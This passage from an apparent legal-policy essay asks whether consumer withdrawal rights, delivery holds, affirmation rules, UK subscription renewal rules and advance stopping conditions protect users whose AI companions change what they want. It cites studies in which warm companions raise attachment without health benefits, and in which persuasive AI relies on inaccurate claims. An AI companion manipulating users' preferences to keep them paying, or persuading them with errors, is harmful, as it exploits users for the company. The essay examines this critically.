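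A companion, then, doesn't obviously change its user more or faster than a coffee mug changes its owner, but it can change more than her attachment to the product. The owner of the $450 pans may come to like them, but if she had been saving for a dentist's bill, she still wants to pay it, and that remains a reason to send the pans back. The companion subscriber would have cancelled because she wanted to make friends. The product weakened that wish, so it took away her reason to leave as well as giving her a reason to stay.

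An AI companion can also respond to a customer's doubts every evening, which a pan cannot, and its maker earns more if the customer stays. The company can test different ways for the companion to talk and use the one that keeps people longest. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, moderately warm versions produced more attachment than either cold or extremely warm ones, so such tests could help a company increase attachment.

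Neither point sharply separates AI from other influences. Dance lessons can displace other interests, and a salesman who telephones on the fourth day is also responding to doubts. The change in the person is a matter of degree, but the extended example shows that a gradual difference can produce an all-or-nothing result. The buyer has almost 13 days on which she would withdraw if the gap halves every seven days, but none if it halves every two and a half days.

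Withdrawal windows fail when a product changes the buyer's wishes about leaving before the influence of the sale has worn off. Not all AI products do this. A tool that sorts invoices leaves its buyer's wishes roughly as they were, and she can judge it as she would a vacuum cleaner. Some products without AI probably do change those wishes. The premise that preferences return to normal has always been an assumption about the particular sale, and it is unusually doubtful for AI companions.

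### When a new wish comes from learning

The stronger objection is that the subscriber may have found out that the product is good. Many people would expect a conversation with a machine to be hollow. If one of them tries it and finds it a comfort after a bad day, she will rightly value it more on the fourteenth day than on the first. A companion is an experience good, and one of the main arguments for having a window is that it lets buyers learn by trying a product, so on this view the window worked as intended when she kept the subscription.

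The objection is correct about many customers. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 45.2 percent of participants came both to like the AI more and to be sadder when conversations ended. We would expect this if they were discovering something they valued or if the AI had changed their tastes, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

Another 23.0 percent became sadder at the end of conversations while liking the AI less. Learning that a product is good doesn't explain this pattern, since these people rated the AI lower. The 23 percent figure should be read with caution, though. Individual ratings vary from week to week, so sorting people by whether their sadness and liking rose or fell will put some in every group by chance. The comparison between versions is more reliable. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. When the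 warm version was also used for personal and emotional conversations, it was one more in every 11.

Evidence about benefits would help to distinguish learning from a change in taste, and so far it gives little support to the learning explanation. Compared with the colder versions, a month with the warmer ones made no discernible difference to participants' emotional health, loneliness or social contact. This doesn't prove that users were mistaken, since a person can reasonably enjoy something that doesn't improve her scores on a health questionnaire. But their growing attachment didn't come with the kind of improvement many of them might have hoped for.

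The feeling of having learned something doesn't settle the question either. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems persuade mostly by supplying large numbers of factual claims. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with changes of opinion. In the 2025 study, the techniques that made AI systems more persuasive also made them less accurate. Someone who believes on day 14 that the product has taught her something valuable may be right, or she may have absorbed many errors.

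Still, a withdrawal right should not restore a person's earlier beliefs regardless of their merit. Participants in the conspiracy study lost some confidence in a poorly supported theory. This is a clear case of learning from an AI, and it is good that the change lasted two months.

One way to tell the cases apart is to look at the person's aim. Learning changes her estimate of how well a product serves that aim, while a preference change alters the aim itself. The companion subscriber wanted to make friends, and by the tenth day she no longer cares much about that. A company could ask new customers what they want from the product and show them their answers two weeks later. This would give them information that a right to withdraw alone doesn't. It would not show whether a new aim was worse than the old one, since people sometimes discover that they are happier alone than they expected.

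A longer cooling-off period doesn't resolve the conflict between the two explanations, because an AI companion's effect on someone's friendships could easily take months to show, and by then the product would have had months to change what she wants.

### What still carries over

The consumer model transfers most directly when AI does the selling without changing the buyer's settled wishes. If a chatbot talks someone into buying a $450 set of pans, the buyer can return them just as buyers could in the 1970s. The only adjustment is to the length of the window, since even fourteen days may be too short if AI sales persuasion fades as slowly as political persuasion. No one has measured how quickly the desire to buy something fades after a chatbot prompts it, so any specific length would be a guess.

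Exit costs matter here too, and the example suggests they matter more for products that users become attached to. Doubling the exit cost from $10 to $20 cut the time in which the buyer would leave from almost 13 days to about four. To make a short window more useful, lawmakers could start by letting subscribers withdraw without talking to the companion first. The EU rule as written already does this, since its withdrawal button leads to a form, but it would need an addition for apps whose only visible exit is through the conversation.

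The third element is notice, and its timing matters more here than it did for pots and pans. A notice at sign-up reaches the subscriber when the pitch is strongest, and by the last day the product has had two weeks to influence her. The EU requires a reminder one to seven days after some hastily concluded financial contracts, and a reminder on that schedule would fall mostly inside the period when the buyer in the example would leave. In the experiment with the posted cash claim, reminders did little and an easier form did more, so an early reminder would probably need to include a way to withdraw.

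Better notice and an easier exit help only people who would want to leave on at least one day of the window. None of the studies described above offered a withdrawal window, so we don't yet know how many such people there are. A trial to find out would not be hard to design. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to three weeks of either the companion app Replika or word games, then checked four weeks later who was still using them. A similar trial could charge participants for a subscription, offer some of them a refund on day 3 and others on day 14, and compare how many accept. If far fewer accepted on day 14, that would fit the extended example, but researchers would still have to work out how many had learned to like the product and how many had merely put off the decision.

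## Exit rules that do not depend on the person wanting to leave

An ordinary withdrawal window only helps a buyer who wants to leave and acts before the deadline. Other rules require less of her. The seller can hold back the product until the period ends, or the contract can lapse unless she confirms it. The law can also reopen the decision at each renewal, or she can arrange beforehand for a fixed condition or another person to end the contract. We can compare these rules by what a buyer changed by the product must still want or do for each one to work.

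### Holding back the product

If the companion subscriber had to wait 14 days for her first conversation, she would reconsider the contract while she still wanted to make friends, because the product would not have changed her yet. In the extended example, the contract would be worth about $68 to her on day 3 and $60 on day 14, so she would gain by withdrawing on any day from day 2 through day 14. Truth in Lending delays loan money in the same way.

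A hold on delivery doesn't cure inertia, because the subscriber still has to withdraw, which Lisa, the Victorian mother, never managed to do.

Much of the research on compulsory delay concerns gun purchases, where lawmakers hope a few days will let anger or despair pass. In January 2024, six US states and the District of Columbia required a wait for every gun purchase, and four states required one for certain types of gun, according to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*. The waits ranged from three to 14 days.

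Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, studied every change in state waiting-period laws since 1970 and found that waiting periods cut gun homicides by roughly 17 percent. Because a state may change its law in response to local violence, which could distort the comparison, the researchers also studied a 1994 federal law that imposed a temporary wait on only some states. The results supported their finding. *Achieving health equity in US suicides* quotes an estimate that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by 7 to 11 percent, or 22 to 35 a year in an average state.

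Another analysis, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, found much smaller effects. It estimated that gun homicides fell by about 1 percent and gun suicides by 2 percent, measured from the fifth year after a law began. It put the probability that waiting periods reduce deaths at 53 percent for homicides and 71 percent for suicides. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* cites a literature review that found "moderate evidence" of fewer gun suicides. The case for waiting periods therefore seems somewhat stronger for suicide than for homicide, but the size of either effect is uncertain.

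These studies counted deaths, so they don't show how many buyers reconsidered and never collected the gun. They also concern a passing state of mind in buyers who don't have the gun yet, so owning it can't have changed them.

A British rule on car insurance provides closer evidence about consumers. Guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance covers the shortfall when a car owner's ordinary insurer pays her less for a wrecked car than she paid or still owes. Dealers sold it as an extra with the car. In September 2015 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, began requiring dealers to give buyers set information and then wait two clear days before concluding the sale, according to *FCA evaluation paper on GAP insurance intervention*, published by the NFDA, a car dealers' trade body.

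According to the FCA's *An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention*, add-on sales were 16 to 23 percent lower than they would have been without the two measures, and shopping around more than doubled. By comparison, very few doorstep buyers withdraw. Some of the drop in insurance sales had causes other than the pause, though. Asset Finance International's *FCA intervention hits GAP sales* reports that some dealers stopped offering the insurance, and the required information may have put off some buyers regardless of the pause.

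The pause probably had more effect than a withdrawal right because it changed what happened when a buyer did nothing. Someone who drove home and forgot about the insurance remained uninsured, whereas under a withdrawal right she would have remained insured.

Delay is most useful when nobody can undo the change afterwards. France's public health code requires a cosmetic surgeon to wait at least 15 days after giving the patient a detailed quote, and the patient cannot shorten the wait. With a right to withdraw after the operation, she could get her fee back but could not undo the surgery.

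The main drawback of a hold is that people decide without having tried the companion, so a buyer who would have enjoyed it may cancel during the wait. A short sample before the wait might help. Results from the one-conversation group in the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggest that a single session may inform a buyer without changing her much, though the trial wasn't designed to test this.

Delay also annoys people who already know what they want. In 1974 Congress barred American home sales from closing until at least 12 days after the buyers received certain disclosures. Some closings took much longer, and some people suspected lenders of stalling to undermine the law. Sovern recounts that angry home buyers mobbed Senator William Proxmire at a Green Bay Packers football game and chanted "down with RESPA", the law's initials. Later rules required the final disclosures only one business day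 before closing.

### Letting silence end the contract

A lawmaker can also make the contract lapse unless the buyer confirms it. The National Consumer Law Center proposed this in its *National Consumer Act* (1970), a model law for the states. The proposal covered sales that a merchant started or closed in person away from the merchant's premises. Balentine quotes the main provisions in *Arizona's Home Solicitation and Referral Sales Act*. The buyer would owe nothing until she affirmed the purchase in a written notice to the merchant. If she didn't do so within ten days, the merchant would have to return her money.

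For purchases over $50 that a customer began and completed at the merchant's premises, the drafters required only a written statement of her right to cancel. The stricter rule therefore applied to sales in which a salesman was most likely to have pressured her.

According to Sovern, Donald Elberson of the Consumer Assembly of Greater New York supported the affirmation rule at the FTC's 1971 hearings. His group thought three days was too short for a buyer to gather the information she needed, but the FTC adopted a three-day right to cancel.

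Wisconsin used the model law's credit provisions as the starting point for the Wisconsin Consumer Act of 1972. It also kept the drafters' phrase "consumer approval transaction" but reversed the effect of silence, so that the contract stands if the customer does nothing. She has three days to cancel, as the Wisconsin Department of Financial Institutions' *Wisconsin Consumer Act Interpretive Opinion* explains.

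The fight over Arizona's much weaker law suggests why few legislatures would have adopted an affirmation rule. The law gave buyers two days to cancel and covered only credit purchases. Even so, a newly formed association of direct sellers said it had collected 31,000 signatures to force a referendum, and in January 1971 a county judge declared the law unconstitutional. The case was on appeal when Balentine's article went to press.

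EU law lets member states adopt a similar rule for telephone sales. A state may require the trader to confirm the offer, and the consumer is then bound only once she has signed it or sent her written consent, so she can decide after the call.

In the extended example, an affirmation rule returns the subscriber's $100 unless she confirms. Suppose confirming and withdrawing each cost her $10 in trouble. Under the affirmation rule, she confirms only if the companion is worth more than $110 to her. With a withdrawal right, she keeps it if it is worth more than $90. If its value is between $90 and $110, she does nothing in either case, so she stays if she has a withdrawal right but not if the rule requires affirmation.

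After the first day, the companion in that example is never worth more than $110 to her, even if its value grows at the faster rate. An affirmation rule would therefore release her on day 14, when a withdrawal right no longer helps.

Now suppose the companion is more attractive and can add up to $60 rather than $40, and that half of the remaining increase still comes every seven days. It would be worth about $98 to her on day 10, $105 on day 14 and $116 on day 28. A ten-day deadline would release her, but if the company first asked her to confirm on day 28, she would readily do so.

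The confirmation must not come too early either. The provisions Balentine quotes set a deadline for affirming but no earliest date, so a salesman could try to get the buyer to affirm in writing before he left her kitchen, while the companion was still worth $120 to her. Michel and Stenzel's confirmation rule avoids this by making the customer wait before confirming.

An affirmation rule, which requires the buyer to confirm the purchase, works better combined with a hold on delivery than either does alone. If an AI sales pitch loses half its influence in 20 to 24 days, a buyer who has not yet received the product needs about three weeks before she is ready to withdraw. If she has to confirm the purchase instead, she can get out of it after about six days by not responding. The British insurance pause worked in much the same way, because the buyer had to wait and the sale did not go through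 automatically.

The cost of an affirmation rule is that people lose things they want, as a whole group did in Harrison's Deakin experiment.

### Reopening the decision at renewal

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gives subscribers reminders and further chances to withdraw. The government laid the detailed regulations before Parliament on 19 October 2026, and they are due to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New UK Subscription Contracts Regime Ready To Go On 1 January 2027*, 2026). Both Houses still had to approve them in mid-November, when Gowling WLG published *The Countdown Is On* (2026). The government had postponed the start to spring 2027 but then moved it forward to January, when most new subscriptions start.

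The rules will apply to subscriptions that people take out on or after January 1, 2027, according to Legal 500's *U.K.'s Subscription Contract Rules Take Effect On January 1, 2027* (2026). They cover most automatically renewing contracts, whether made online, by telephone or in person. Mondaq's *UK Subscription Contract Rules Now Start In January 2027* lists the exceptions, which include insurance, utilities, healthcare, education and gambling.

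| Event | Reminder | Right to withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | None, but the company must state the key terms | 14 days |
| A free or discounted trial turns into a full-price plan | Before the first full payment | 14 days |
| A weekly or monthly plan continues | About every six months | None |
| A plan renews for 12 months or more | Two, one of them earlier | 14 days |

Each reminder must state when the renewal takes effect, how much the company will charge and how to cancel. When a new withdrawal window opens, the company must also send a separate notice stating when the window begins and ends, according to Mondaq's *No More Subscription Traps*. If the notice is missing or wrong, the window lasts longer.

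Suppose a woman pays £120 for a year of an AI companion and forgets about the renewal. If she withdraws ten days into the second year, she owes about £3 and gets the rest of the renewal payment back.

A customer can waive the initial cooling-off period in return for immediate access to digital content, but not the later ones, according to Reed Smith's *Enforcement delay and waiver dismay*. Companies had warned that people would "binge and cancel", for example by watching a whole series and then asking for a refund. The government decided that protecting consumers mattered more, and a customer who withdraws still pays for what she has used. If the law classes a companion as digital content, its user could have a firmer right to withdraw when her free trial ends than on the day she signs up.

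The UK government's *Government response to consultation* estimates that consumers spend £1.6 billion a year on subscriptions they don't want. It attributes about 3.6 million of these subscriptions to trials that turned into paid plans, and another 1.3 million to automatic renewal. The new rules should help these consumers, since they already want to stop paying.

By contrast, the companion subscriber in the extended example would not withdraw when her second window opened after a 30-day free trial. The companion would be worth about $98 to her by then, and she would withdraw only if it were worth less than $90. Another window a year later would help her only if she had changed again, perhaps because the novelty had worn off or she had begun to miss having friends. If her attachment kept growing, she would be less willing to leave at each renewal.

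### Deciding in advance or asking someone else

A person who expects to change could decide on the first day what should end the arrangement. The companion subscriber could tell the company to close her account if she talked to the companion for more than an hour a day for two weeks. The company would then close it even if she did not want to leave.

British gambling law already allows something similar. A gambler can register with GAMSTOP, the national self-exclusion scheme, which bars him from every online gambling company licensed in Britain for six months, one year or five years. He cannot shorten the period once it has begun, even if he desperately wants to gamble. A condition that applied only to one companion app would be much weaker, because the user could download another the same evening.

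Medical law gives people less power over their later selves. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, an adult can refuse a treatment in advance, and doctors must respect a valid refusal. But the refusal takes effect only if she has lost the capacity to decide for herself, and she can withdraw it while she has that capacity. The companion subscriber can still decide for herself, so a condition modeled on this rule would stop binding her as soon as she objected.

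A stopping condition also has to depend on something the company can measure. The company can count a user's hours but not the invitations she declines, and hours are a poor guide to whether she is losing interest in friends. Because the company earns more if the condition never takes effect, someone outside it would have to check its records.

She could instead give a friend or relative the power to end the subscription. American lending law offers a limited precedent, because one co-owner of a home can rescind a loan secured by it for both owners. But that co-owner has a stake in the contract, since the lender could take their home too.

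Laws in 21 American states and the District of Columbia, often called red flag laws, give power to people with no such stake. Family members, the police and, in rare cases, doctors can ask a civil court to order the temporary removal of someone's gun, as *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* explains. The owner doesn't have to agree, but the person asking has to persuade the court.

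Evidence that removing guns this way saves lives is mixed. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* describes Gius's study of gun-seizure laws in Connecticut and Indiana. Gius compared each state with a weighted combination of states without such laws. Homicides fell in Connecticut after its 1999 law, but gun homicides rose in Indiana after its 2005 law.

An outsider's power works only if the outsider notices the problem. Housemates may see that someone has stopped going out, but a woman who has just moved to a new city may have nobody close enough to notice, which is why she wanted a companion.

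### When the person is eager to renew

The table compares what each rule requires of someone whom the product has already changed.

| Design | What she must still want or do | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal window | Want to leave and act in time | Few doorstep buyers use it | Returns and refunds |
| Hold on delivery | Withdraw or decline before the product has changed her | Insurance pause cut sales by 16 to 23 percent; gun studies disagree | Deciding without experience |
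| Contract lapses unless confirmed | Want it too little to confirm | None of 60 people confirmed without a prompt | People lose things they want |
| New window at renewal | Want to leave by then and act in time | British rules not yet in force | Notices and part refunds |
| Advance stopping condition | Nothing, if she cannot revoke it | Legal precedent in gambling | Her earlier decision overrules her present one |
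| Another person can stop it | Nothing, but the other person must act | Mixed results for gun removal | An outsider overrules her |

An ordinary cooling-off window, an affirmation rule and a window at renewal all fail if using the product makes someone eager to continue. She lets both windows close without cancelling, and she confirms when the affirmation rule requires it. The affirmation rule takes the most eagerness to defeat, because she has to want the product enough to make some effort to keep it.

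A hold on delivery can stop some people from starting, but it doesn't give the others a way out later. If a buyer goes ahead after the wait, the companion can change her as quickly as it would have without the wait.

Only the last two designs can end the contract against the wishes of a determined user, and they do so by overruling her.

### Whether an earlier self should decide

Defenders of contract law attacked the first cooling-off rules for letting buyers go back on their word. Amway's general counsel told senators in 1968 that such a law would undermine the foundation of contract law, according to Sovern. David Yoho, who led the Surfa-Shield Institute, asked the FTC in 1971 how much society would change if people could give their word and then take it back. Both believed that a decision should bind a person who later changes her mind.

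A stopping condition also lets an earlier decision bind a later self, so someone who holds this view cannot object to the condition for that reason alone. But a contract binds a person partly because someone else has relied on it. If the companion subscriber drops a condition she set only for her own benefit, she hasn't broken a promise to anyone. Enforcing the condition is justified only if she judged better on the first day than when she dropped it, which is hard to show.

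On the first day she could only imagine using the companion, but by the tenth she has used it for many hours. The student who has come to love dancing also knows more than she did before her first lesson. If she had signed an instruction to end her lessons once they cost more than $200 a month, enforcing it would take away something she has good reason to value.

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. Many readers side with the young man, probably because they share his ideals. If he had planned in his youth to evict the peasants and had grown kinder with age, few would want his wife to keep her promise.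 The order in which he held the two views doesn't settle which should prevail.

Giving the power to another person adds a risk of abuse. A controlling husband could use it to cut his wife off from her only confidant. Red flag laws reduce that risk by requiring a court order, but a court hearing would be excessive for a $15 subscription.

One reply to these objections is that outsiders influence the decision even when it is left to her present self. The company has been influencing her since the first evening and earns money if she stays. Sellers can also use an exit right as a defence. Sovern reports that First Alliance, a predatory lender, argued in the media during litigation over a loan that the borrower had had two chances to rescind. Her present wish may therefore not be fully her own, but it doesn't follow that anyone else knows better what she should do.

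Another reply is to make the rule voluntary, like gambling self-exclusion, so that the subscriber follows a rule she chose rather than one an outsider imposed. But people who underestimate how much a product will change them won't see any need for such a rule. Companies could be required to ask every new subscriber whether she wants one, but they would also design the screen on which she answers and could use it to influence her choice.

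Ending a subscription by mistake does less harm when the person can easily return. A subscriber whose film service lapses can sign up again in a minute, and some people in the study of replaced payment cards came back. A mistake does more harm when the person depends on the product or cannot recover what she had, such as months of conversations. A rule that ends companion subscriptions would at least need to require companies to keep subscribers' data long enough for them to return.

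A compulsory pause would overrule her for less time. Suppose the company suspends the account for two weeks after the first month and renews it only if she asks. In the version of the extended example where use can add up to $60, the companion is worth about $116 to her on day 28, so without a pause she would renew. If the value added by use fades during the pause as fast as it grew, halving every seven days, the companion will be worth about $74 to her by the end, and she won't pay another $100. If it doesn't fade, she will renew.

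The calculation depends on an untested assumption about how attachment fades. Attachment could grow at first, since a user may want the companion most in the first few days without it, so the company should ask for her decision only at the end of the pause. Two weeks might also be too short for a heavy user, and the pause itself could harm a person in distress.
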